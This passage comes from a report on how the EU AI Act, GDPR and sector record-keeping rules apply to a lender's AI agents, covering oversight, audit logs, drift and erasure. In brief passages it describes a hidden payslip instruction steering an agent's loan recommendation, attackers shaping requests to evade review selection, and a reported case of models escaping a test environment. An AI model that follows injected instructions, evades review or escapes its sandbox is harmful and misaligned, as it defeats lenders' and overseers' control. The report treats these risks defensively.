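The deadline matters because, as *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out, a person can intervene only with authority and enough time before the action takes effect. The time a file was open is limited evidence of review, since the officer may have been away from the desk. But if an officer decided 400 credit files in one day, those reviews would not be credible, whatever the other fields showed.

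An override rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose officers override 1% of the agent's recommendations, but colleagues who assess a sample of the same files without seeing those recommendations reach a different decision in 10% of cases. The gap suggests that the recommendations are influencing the officers. Checking which decisions were right would show whether that influence does harm.

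The lender can also test its reviewers directly. EDPS describes airport X-ray systems that insert fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately tell screeners whether they caught each one. The lender could do the same with invented refund requests that employees should refuse, provided its payment system can't pay them. The share that reviewers catch would be better evidence than a large number of recorded clicks.

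### Recording the interaction, action by action

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 proposal, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It proposes that the log should also record:

- when authority passes between the person and the system;
- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice;
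- the points at which a person exercised oversight;
- signs that the person and the system understood each other, and corrections when they did not;
- who owned the final decision.

The second item would be especially useful under SCHUFA. If officers adopt 99% of the agent's refusals, the log would contain evidence that the agent acts more like a decision-maker, even if the lender calls it an adviser. The proposal is a technical interpretation of the Act's logging article, which does not list these fields. Its examples are an invented hiring process and the Air Canada case.

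*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the Commission's Futurium discussion forum, argues that a company has to show oversight of an agent for each consequential action, with a recorded decision and reason, because individually permitted calls can cause harm in combination. The post is not a Commission position, and it promotes an open-source tool that produces such records. Another forum member, Remy Wehrung, objected that the first question should be why anyone gave the agent those permissions together, and that checking everything would amount to permanent prior authorisation. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, replied that banks already score every transaction automatically and send only a small share to people.

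Article 14 requires oversight during use but leaves open how detailed the evidence must be. Recording every consequential action is a reasonable way to show what reviewers could have stopped. It adds little work, whereas having a person review every action overwhelms reviewers.

### Fewer approvals, and who chooses them

Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a person would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It may not satisfy even the letter, since the article requires effective oversight. They want the engine to refer an action to a person only when its rules require human judgement, and to show that person the relevant history. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Users rejected only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, though they may have rejected many plans for reasons other than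 safety.

If the lender's engine sent a reviewer 40 requests a day instead of 400, the reviewer could spend 12 minutes on each. Suppose a reviewer of all 400 would catch 13.6% of the bad requests, as in Anthropic's test, and a reviewer of 40 would catch 67.5% of the bad ones among them, as with the full log in Hossain's experiment. The second reviewer would catch more bad requests overall if the 40 included more than about 20% of all the bad ones. A random selection would include 10% on average, so the engine would need to be only about twice as good as chance. This is a rough guide because the two rates come from different tasks, but it suggests that even mediocre selection can be worthwhile.

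The objection is that reviewers then see only what the engine selects. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers never see a violation their monitoring software misses, and the software missed about 13 of 120 violations in their tests. An attacker who learns the selection rules can also shape requests so that they narrowly avoid review. When the same software writes the summary, the reviewer relies on it both to select cases and to describe them, so the researchers link each statement in the summary to the recorded events behind it.

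Past approvals are a poor basis for deciding which requests to stop showing the user. Yan suggests that repeated approvals for one recipient could lead the system to propose a permanent rule, which the user would confirm. But *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so the user might confirm the rule as carelessly as they approved the requests.

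The lender can check the engine by having employees review a random sample of the actions it allowed. If they review 300 and find no violations, the lender can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate among allowed actions is below 1%, assuming the employees would recognise a violation. The EDPS cautions that such reviews happen after the harm, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error.

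The lender can usually correct such an error in a refund by paying or reclaiming money. But if the engine exempts a loan refusal from human review, the refusal is a decision based solely on automated processing, which the lender may make only on one of the grounds in Article 22.

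## What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act requires human oversight, risk management, security, logging and monitoring for high-risk systems, among other duties. Most of these duties start to apply to the lender's credit recommendations on 2 December 2027.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an online answer for companies, explains that the existing definitions cover them. The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as software that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. A July 2026 amendment added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act without defining it, and only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess products.

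An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended use can be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education and access to essential services. The classification does not depend on the software's design. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same architecture that summarises meeting notes is not.

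Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud, so it covers the lender's credit recommendations. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not systems that profile people. An automated assessment of somebody's finances is profiling, so the lender's agent does not qualify for the exemption, even though it only prepares recommendations.

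The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may narrow the credit entry. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guidelines limit the entry to "essential" services, which include bank accounts and mortgages but not premium credit cards. Ordinary consumer loans fall between these examples. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use, so the lender should assume that the entry covers its loans. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a software vendor, reports that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of 2026.

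Answering customers, refunding fees and sending routine e-mails are not in Annex III, but the lender still has to keep them separate from credit work. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines also cover agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. If the service agent asks a customer about income and passes the answer to the agent that assesses loans, both are probably part of one high-risk system. A refund agent with no access to loan applications is much easier to keep out of that system.

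### How a lender becomes a provider

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. A lender that builds an agent on a rented model and puts it to use under its own name is both provider and deployer. A lender that buys a customer-service agent and later uses it to assess borrowers changes the system's intended purpose and so takes on the provider's duties.

If a supplier presents a system as suitable for almost any task, the system counts as high-risk under the draft guidelines unless the supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's advertising shows the product assessing borrowers.

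*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's July amendment, requires a supplier to give technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing to a customer that becomes the provider. A supplier is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A lender that ignored this restriction would have the provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to meet them.

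A provider must also have a written agreement with any company whose models, tools or services it builds into a high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider will receive. The lender would normally need such an agreement with the outside scoring company, and could use it to secure scoring records that it could not otherwise demand.

### The timetable after the July 2026 amendment

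Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses would have begun. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the postponement was due to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| Date | What starts to apply |
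|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation; measures to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

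The lender therefore has some duties already. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires providers of systems that generate text, images or sound to mark the output in a machine-readable way, with some exceptions. The policy engine can hold back a chat's first message if it lacks the AI notice, and the log can show that the customer received the notice. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's e-mails reach people who never chose to use it and may not know that software wrote them. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the rules on 2 August, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

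A credit system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Under the recitals of the original Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines. A lender that replaces its agent's model every few months may soon lose this exemption, since any replacement could end it. To rely on the exemption, the lender would need a record of every version it had used.

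### Seven duties and what the tools contribute

The amendment postponed Articles 9 to 26 for Annex III uses but did not change the wording of the articles on risk management, logs, security and access to logs. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. But Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk does not apply to credit until December 2027.

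| Article | What it requires | What an engine or log contributes | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The provider identifies, reduces and keeps reviewing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Limits on some harmful actions; data on refusals and errors | Finding the risks and deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 12: automatic logs | The system can record relevant events throughout its lifetime | The log itself | Deciding which events are relevant |
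| 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | The system reaches an appropriate level of each and maintains it | Limits on what a hijacked agent can do | Measuring accuracy; testing against attacks; protecting the engine and log |
| 19 and 26(6): retention | Provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Storage and scheduled deletion | Choosing the right period; obtaining logs that others control |
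| 21: access for authorities | The provider supplies documents and logs on a reasoned request | Records that staff can search and export | Showing from them that the system meets the Act |
| 72: monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's lifetime | Much of the data | Collecting data on outcomes; analysing it; correcting faults |
| 73: serious incidents | The provider reports them, normally within 15 days | Alerts and the order of events | Recognising an incident, investigating it and filing the report |

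The lender has other duties that a policy engine or audit log does little to help it meet. It has to check the quality of any data used to train the system, write technical documentation, run a quality-management system and register the system in an EU database. As a deployer that assesses creditworthiness, it must analyse the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, though the amendment lets it reuse parts of its data protection assessment. It also has to tell applicants that it is using the system, and explain the system's role in a decision to anyone the decision significantly affects.

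The provider of a credit system checks its own compliance before launch, and no outside body has to examine the agent. The lender may therefore learn of a gap in its evidence only when an authority asks to see the evidence.

### Risk management and security

Under Article 9, the provider should first remove or reduce risks through design, then add safeguards against those it cannot remove, and then give deployers information and training. If the agent that assesses loans doesn't need to send e-mail, the lender should remove its e-mail tool before writing a rule about which e-mails to block.

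The article also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand. The Act therefore does not require an agent to behave identically every time. The lender could, for example, require the same recommendation in at least 98% of repeated runs on the same file.

Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires providers to enforce an agent's permissions outside the model, which is what a policy engine does. They say an agent that summarises e-mails should have permission to read them but not to send or delete them. It should have no more rights than the person it is working for, and should receive login credentials only for the action it is about to take. Article 15 doesn't mention these details, which are the researchers' reading of its general requirement for resilience against attack.

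Nannini and colleagues cite a survey which found that current defences do not prevent an attacker from doing harm through actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, an instruction hidden in a payslip could lead the lender's agent to recommend a loan it should refuse, even if the agent makes only permitted tool calls.

Article 15 also covers ordinary mistakes. An agent that misreads seasonal incomes can follow every rule in the engine and still be too inaccurate. The provider has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which means measuring it. Under the amendment, a system that meets the security requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements, also satisfies the AI Act's security requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them.

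### What Article 12 says about logs

The European Commission's *Article 12* text is short. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to record events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
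- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. This requirement doesn't apply to the lender.

Article 12 does not require a tamper-evident log, and it does not mention hash chains, digital signatures, tool calls or any file format. A vendor may recommend a hash-chained record of every tool call as a way to comply, but would be wrong to say the article requires one. The lender may still want such a record, because it is better evidence if somebody disputes a decision.

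A complete record of tool calls can also fail to satisfy Article 12. For example, the company that supplies the lender's model might replace it overnight with a new version that makes the same calls but is stricter with self-employed applicants. The replacement is plainly relevant to identifying a substantial modification, but it is not a tool call. The lender could probably leave out a call that looks up a branch's opening hours. Article 12 requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the lender has to work out which events matter for credit and write down why.

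### Keeping logs and showing them to authorities

Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, subject to other laws, including data protection law. Six months will rarely be enough for credit decisions, since consumer loans run for years and disputes can arise at any time. If the lender refuses an applicant on 10 January 2028 and deletes the log six months later, it will no longer have the log when the applicant complains in September. Financial institutions must also keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires of them.

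Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. If the model's supplier keeps the record of which model version ran and then deletes it, the lender does not breach its retention duty. But the lender would still lack the record when it needed to explain the decision, which is another reason to settle access to such records in the contract.

An authority that asks a provider for logs must give reasons and protect confidential information. For the lender's credit system, the authority will normally be the national financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office supervises agents whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The amendment makes an exception for systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their services.

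Article 21 requires all the documents needed to show that the system complies, so handing over a log meets only part of it. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For misleading an authority, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1%. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, and now also to somewhat larger ones.

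### Monitoring and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how the system performs after launch. An audit trail shows that the agent recommended refusing a loan, but not whether the applicant would have repaid it. The lender will need other data, such as repayment rates, complaints and the results of second assessments by employees. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, such as the scoring company's. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the credit duties begin, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

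The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, the most likely kind of serious incident at a lender. Suppose an employee discovers that the agent has been giving part-time workers lower scores for three months, and that most of those affected are women. This could be unlawful discrimination and therefore a serious incident, even though every log entry looks like an ordinary refusal.

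The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. The lender should therefore send new applications to employees and preserve the faulty version, because correcting it at once would overwrite the evidence.

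Companies do not always report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after its models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. That duty comes from separate rules for the most capable models, but the lender's alerts are likewise useful only if somebody has the job of deciding whether to report them.

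### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are general. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write European standards that supply the technical detail. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the requirements that the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they must show that their methods are adequate.

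| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Working draft in early 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Recording events in AI system logs | Final draft in spring 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in October 2026 |

These three standards depend on each other and on further standards for risk, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues explain that the quality-management standard, EN 18286, requires a provider to identify which requirements apply to its system and choose how to meet them, but most of the methods are in the other standards. A lender that followed only EN 18286 would have a well-organised process but might still have an inadequate log. A published standard creates the presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it.

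Any detailed list of what an agent should log will probably come from prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970. The lender could follow such a list to gain the presumption, but a different log would not automatically breach Article 12. The standards may also fit agents poorly. The Future Society, a policy institute, concluded that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues, who report this conclusion, are more optimistic, but they also describe the standards as only a partial answer.

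### When an agent changes after its assessment

The provider must assess a high-risk system before launch and again after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee or plan for, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition suits a software update with a date and a version number, but it fits less well when an agent changes gradually without anyone deciding to change it.

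Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Expected adaptation.** The agent chooses among documented tools or retrieves documents while it works. If the provider foresaw and tested this, it is not a substantial modification.
- **Continued learning.** The model's internal values change as it learns from its work. If the first assessment did not cover this, it may be a substantial modification.
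- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to combine its tools, or builds up a memory across conversations that gradually alters its behaviour. This is the hardest case, because there may be no single moment of change.

The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply with the Act. If a provider cannot tell whether an agent still behaves as it did when assessed, the provider cannot know whether the assessment still applies. The provider therefore cannot show that the agent remains accurate and robust, that people can oversee it effectively, or that the logs and monitoring work as intended. The paper appeared in April 2026 and described these requirements as already binding. Since the July amendment, the conclusion applies to new credit systems only from December 2027.

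This argument depends largely on the word "untraceable". A provider that cannot detect changes in its agent cannot show that nothing has changed. The paper does not measure how many agents this applies to, but it cites one study in which researchers measured drift in groups of agents, which suggests that at least some drift is traceable. The Act also requires appropriate levels of accuracy and acceptable remaining risk, so a provider should not have to explain every variation between runs.

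The lender can make drift easier to trace with a fixed test. Suppose it runs the agent 20 times on the same 1,000 past applications before launch, and the agent recommends between 592 and 609 approvals each time. Six months later, the same test produces 561. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop, so the lender should investigate. Without the first 20 runs, it could not tell whether a difference of about 40 was normal.

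The total number of approvals can stay the same even when the agent's decisions change, for example if it approves 30 more salaried applicants and 30 fewer self-employed ones. The lender should therefore also compare results for each type of applicant. It needs to include some recent applications, since a fixed set will not show how the agent handles new kinds of income.

To find the cause, the lender needs to know what changed. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's tools, memory and policy rules at regular intervals, and setting thresholds at which a change in behaviour triggers a new assessment. The model version and the standing instructions belong in these snapshots too. If only the model version has changed, the lender can rerun the test with the old version, provided the supplier still offers it.

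A policy engine limits one kind of drift, because an agent cannot start using a tool that the engine forbids. It does not stop an agent from gradually becoming harsher while using the same tools. Even after the lender finds the cause, people still have to decide whether the change was foreseen in the first assessment and whether it affects compliance.

### Guidance on agents and the limits of product law

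The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. In April 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considered the existing rules applicable while the AI Office was still assessing the new risks. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published a month later, deal only with classification. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply the requirements, including those on logs, and on the duties of deployers.

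It is less clear how the Act applies before an agent is launched. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Several companies' models have reached real outside systems during tests, before either step. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, but Gori said experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a company releases a model.

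The Act exempts testing before launch, except in real-world conditions. A lender can therefore try out its credit agent on past applications without triggering the high-risk duties. Once those duties apply, a lender that wants to test the agent on actual applicants before launch will normally need their informed consent and a plan approved by the authority. The lender must also be able to reverse or disregard the agent's recommendations.

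## Data protection law as a reason to log and a limit on logging

The AI Act's high-risk duties are a year away for the lender, but the GDPR already covers everything its agent does with customers' data. The GDPR gives the lender several reasons to keep an audit trail, but also limits the trail because the entries contain customers' messages, extracts from their files and details of employees' work.

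Under the GDPR, the lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A company that processes data on the lender's behalf, such as one that hosts its logs, is a processor.

### What the tools contribute to six duties

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to show that it follows the regulation's principles, a duty called accountability. The audit trail can show that the agent opened a customer's fee record at 14:01 while handling a refund, but not that the lender had a lawful reason to process the data. Somebody has to work out that reason before the agent starts.

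Article 30 requires "records of processing activities", which are general descriptions rather than logs. The lender's entry for refunds would state the purpose, the kinds of customers and data involved, who receives the data and, where possible, when the lender will erase it. Logs do not replace this entry, but they can show that it is out of date, for example if the agent has started sending customers' income data to a company that the entry doesn't list.

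A policy engine helps most with Articles 25 and 32. Article 25 requires data protection by design, including default settings that limit processing to the data needed for each purpose. Once people have decided which data each task needs, the engine can stop an agent that answers questions about opening hours from reading credit files. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk and is regularly tested. The engine can block a disclosure and the audit trail can help staff detect one, but people have to assess the risks, run the tests and decide who may read the logs. A filter that searches outgoing e-mails for personal data supports both duties, although Kaptein and colleagues point out that it can't detect whether the agent read a restricted file beforehand.

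Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The article always requires one for systematic, extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similar effects, so the lender must assess its credit recommendations. Test logs can show which data the agent uses, but people must judge whether it needs that data and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The assessment should cover the log as well as the agent.

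Article 33 gives the lender 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the agent e-mails one customer's credit file to another on Monday and an employee notices at 09:00 on Tuesday, the deadline is 09:00 on Friday. The notification must include the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the lender's response. A searchable trail helps staff quickly find every similar e-mail, but they still have to judge the consequences and, if the risk is high, tell the customer whose file was sent. The lender can send details to the authority in stages, and must document even the breaches it doesn't report.

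An audit trail does not help with AI tools that bypass it. Digital Watch's *EDPS warns Shadow AI creates hidden data protection risks* reports a June 2026 warning about employees who use AI tools without their organisation's approval. If a loan officer pastes a credit file into a private chatbot account, the lender may never learn of the breach.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting data breaches to 96 hours and limiting notification to high-risk breaches. The proposed changes to the GDPR were still under discussion in July 2026, according to *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026), a note by the law firm SKW Schwarz.

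### Personal data inside the log

The principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires. If the agent opens a whole credit file to find one fee and the recorder saves everything the tool returned, the log holds a second copy of the customer's income, debts and address, perhaps where more employees can read it. The lender needs only the fee record and its version number to prove what the engine relied on.

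Customers also volunteer information. If a customer explains a late payment by mentioning surgery, the log then contains health data, which the GDPR allows organizations to process only under additional conditions.

Purpose limitation restricts later uses of logs. If the lender keeps chats to resolve disputes, its marketing department can't simply search them for people who might want a loan. The same principle protects employees. Records of how long an officer had a file open and how often the officer disagreed with the agent would help show that the review was real, but collecting them also means monitoring the officer closely. The lender has to tell its officers about the monitoring, have a legal basis for it, and avoid quietly using the records to score their performance.

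Under Article 15, customers can ask for a copy of their personal data, including data in the log, and the lender normally has one month to reply. The copy must not harm other people's rights. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a 2023 case about a bank's logs, the EU Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why employees had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done so. The lender could therefore give customer 20718 the time and outcome of the refund approval and leave out E-112's name.

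### A customer asks for erasure

Suppose customer 20718 received the €250 refund but also demanded compensation because the wrongly charged fee had made a rent payment fail, and the lender refused. The customer closes the account on 15 January 2027 and asks the lender to erase everything.

The lender needs a legal basis for holding each item. It used the fee record to perform its contract with the customer, which is a basis under Article 6(1)(b). It keeps the payment record to meet a legal obligation, under Article 6(1)(c). EU anti-money-laundering law requires firms to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after the business relationship ends, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU data protection authorities, notes in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The lender keeps the approval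 and the complaint under Article 6(1)(f), because it has a legitimate interest in being able to answer a claim. It doesn't rely on consent for any of these records, so the customer has no consent to withdraw.

Article 17(1) gives a right to erasure only on certain grounds. The relevant ones here are that the lender no longer needs the data for its purpose, or that the customer objects to processing based on legitimate interests and the lender has no overriding reason to continue. The customer can't use an objection to remove the payment record, because the right to object doesn't cover processing required by law.

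Even where a ground for erasure exists, Article 17(3) lets the lender keep the data it needs to comply with EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The demand for compensation makes a claim realistic. Without such a sign of a dispute, the legal claims exception would be harder to rely on, because if the mere possibility of a lawsuit were enough, a company could keep all its personal data.

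| Part of the record | Reason to keep it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's identity; amount, date and account of the refund | Anti-money-laundering law | Keep until at least 15 January 2032 |
| Rule applied, E-112's approval, messages about the fee and compensation | Defence against a claim | Keep until the time limit for suing expires |
| Messages about the customer's operation | None | Erase now |
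| Copy of the full credit file in a debugging log | None | Erase now |

Respondents to a consultation by the EDPB (2026) described tensions between the GDPR and anti-money-laundering duties. In this case the lender can comply with both by dividing the record. If its log stored each conversation as one block, the lender would have to keep too much or delete too much.

The lender must reply within a month, or within three if the request is complex. It has to explain what it is keeping and why, and tell the customer about the right to complain to the authority or go to court. It must also tell companies that received the data about any erasure, unless this is impossible or disproportionately difficult. The audit trail helps identify those companies because it shows where the agent sent the data.

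If the lender is about to delete a chat that a customer needs for a claim, Article 18 lets the customer require the lender to keep it and use it for little else.

### Designs that make deletion easier

The lender could keep its record of decisions separate from the content behind them. One store would hold the rule version, the result, the times and the approval, and another would hold messages and documents. Fewer employees would need access to the content, and the lender could delete it sooner. However, decisions would be harder to explain once the content was deleted. If a customer claimed that the agent had misquoted an interest rate, a record that it sent an e-mail at 14:05 would not show what rate it quoted.

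Separate stores also allow separate retention periods. The EDPB says controllers should set the period for each piece of data according to its purpose, and should not assume that a tamper-proof record justifies keeping data for as long as the record exists. Separate periods are harder to administer than one period for the whole log, and someone must be able to suspend deletion when a dispute begins.

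Pseudonyms reduce the harm from a leak. The lender could replace customer numbers with random codes and store the list linking codes to customers separately, so engineers could study refused refunds without knowing whose they were. The codes are still personal data for the lender, because it has the list. Replacing customer numbers also doesn't remove names that customers type into messages.

Whether the codes in the logs are personal data for another organisation depends on whether it could identify the customers. The Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a consultation draft, apply this to outside companies. A firm that analyses logs on the lender's behalf must treat the codes as personal data, because a processor is in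 the same position as its controller. An independent research institute might be able to treat them as anonymous if it had no realistic way to identify anyone, but a contractual promise not to try would not be enough by itself.

### When a hash is personal data

Deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. To delete content without breaking the chain, the lender can store the content elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain.

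An ordinary hash may still reveal whom an entry concerns. Suppose the hashed text is "Refund €250 to customer 20718 for the fee of 9 November". Somebody who knows the wording, amount and date could use an ordinary computer to calculate the hash for all 100,000 five-digit customer numbers in less than a second and see which one matches.

Adding a long random value, called a salt, to the content before hashing prevents this guessing as long as the salt stays secret. The EDPB says even a salted hash is personal data. Once the controller deletes the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, provided the salt was well chosen and never leaked and the hash method remains unbroken.

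The lender should use a different salt for each item. If one secret key covered the whole log, deleting it to erase one customer's data would make it impossible to verify anyone else's. With separate salts, the lender has many more secret values to protect and eventually remove from every backup. After deletion, the chain proves that an entry existed at 14:02 but not what it contained, so the lender should delete only evidence it no longer needs for a claim.

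These guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them exclude chains that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain. It considers an unsalted hash generally inadequate for public blockchains. Its advice on salted hashes is less consistent. In one passage it prefers keyed hashes and similar proofs to storing the data itself on a chain, but in another it advises against putting personal data on a chain even in hashed form. A lender that publishes only one combined hash for a large batch of salted entries would take much less risk than one publishing a hash for each customer. The EDPB also recommends other tools for anyone who doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

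### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's plans to delete its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and it and other publishers sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete, which it usually removed within 30 days, and any that privacy laws might require it to erase. OpenAI objected, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

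OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the case. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that it should be allowed to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but Stein rejected that objection too in January 2026. Removing the identifying details made the disclosure more acceptable to the court.

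An EU lender that received such an order from a US court could not rely on the GDPR's legal basis for complying with a legal obligation, or on the matching exception to erasure, because both cover only obligations under EU or member state law. It would have to rely on something else, such as the exception for legal claims, which permits only what the claim requires. It would have a stronger case for a narrow order if it could preserve the records of customers involved in the dispute without suspending deletion for everyone else. A court cannot obtain data that the lender properly deleted before any dispute arose, but deleting data afterwards could lead to penalties.

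### What data protection authorities have said about agents

A January 2026 report on agents by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. The risks it lists include purposes set too broadly, processing of more data than a task requires, and complexity that makes it harder for people to exercise their rights. Its examples of poor design include agents connected to databases they don't need, and agents that nobody can monitor or stop. A lender that logs everything so that it can monitor its agents could collect more data than it needs.

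The ICO's report has limited legal weight. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the ICO does not present it as guidance. In the ICO's press release *AI'll get that* (2026), executive director William Malcolm said the office would work with developers and deployers during the year so they understood what the law requires.

The EDPS was more pessimistic in its report on emerging technologies, *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025). It warned that systems of several cooperating agents may find new uses for personal data as they pursue their goals, and that rights such as access and erasure would be "very difficult to achieve". One reason is that agents can retain information between tasks. If the lender's agent keeps its own notes about customers, erasing a customer's log entries will not remove the notes. The EDPS offers no measurements of the difficulty,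 which depends partly on how the system is designed. A lender that allows its agent to store notes only in one place, labelled by customer, can find and delete them.

A passage on smart contracts in the EDPB's July 2026 guidelines applies to agents by analogy. Smart contracts are programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain. Where Article 22 covers a decision made this way, the person must be able to contest it and obtain human intervention even after the program has run, whatever the blockchain records. Likewise, a loan refusal by the lender's agent would not be final just because an unalterable log entry records it. The EDPB is also preparing guidelines on pseudonymisation, which should help the lender decide how to treat coded logs.

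Spain's authority, the AEPD, published more detailed guidance in February 2026. Pliauškaitė, writing in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, a newsletter for privacy professionals, calls it the first of its kind from a European authority. Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* describes the guidance's "Rule of 2", under which a system should never combine all three of uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action. The lender's service agent combines them when it reads a customer's message, opens a credit file and pays a refund without approval. To follow the rule, the lender could give the agent access to fee records only, or require an employee to approve every refund.

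## Record-keeping duties in finance, health care, employment and US consumer law

Data protection law mostly leaves a company to work out how long it needs each record. Older rules for particular industries often state how many years to keep a record, and some specify how to store it. Few mention AI, but they apply to an agent when it does something they already cover, such as sending messages, opening files or helping make decisions.

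### Brokerage records under SEC Rule 17a-4

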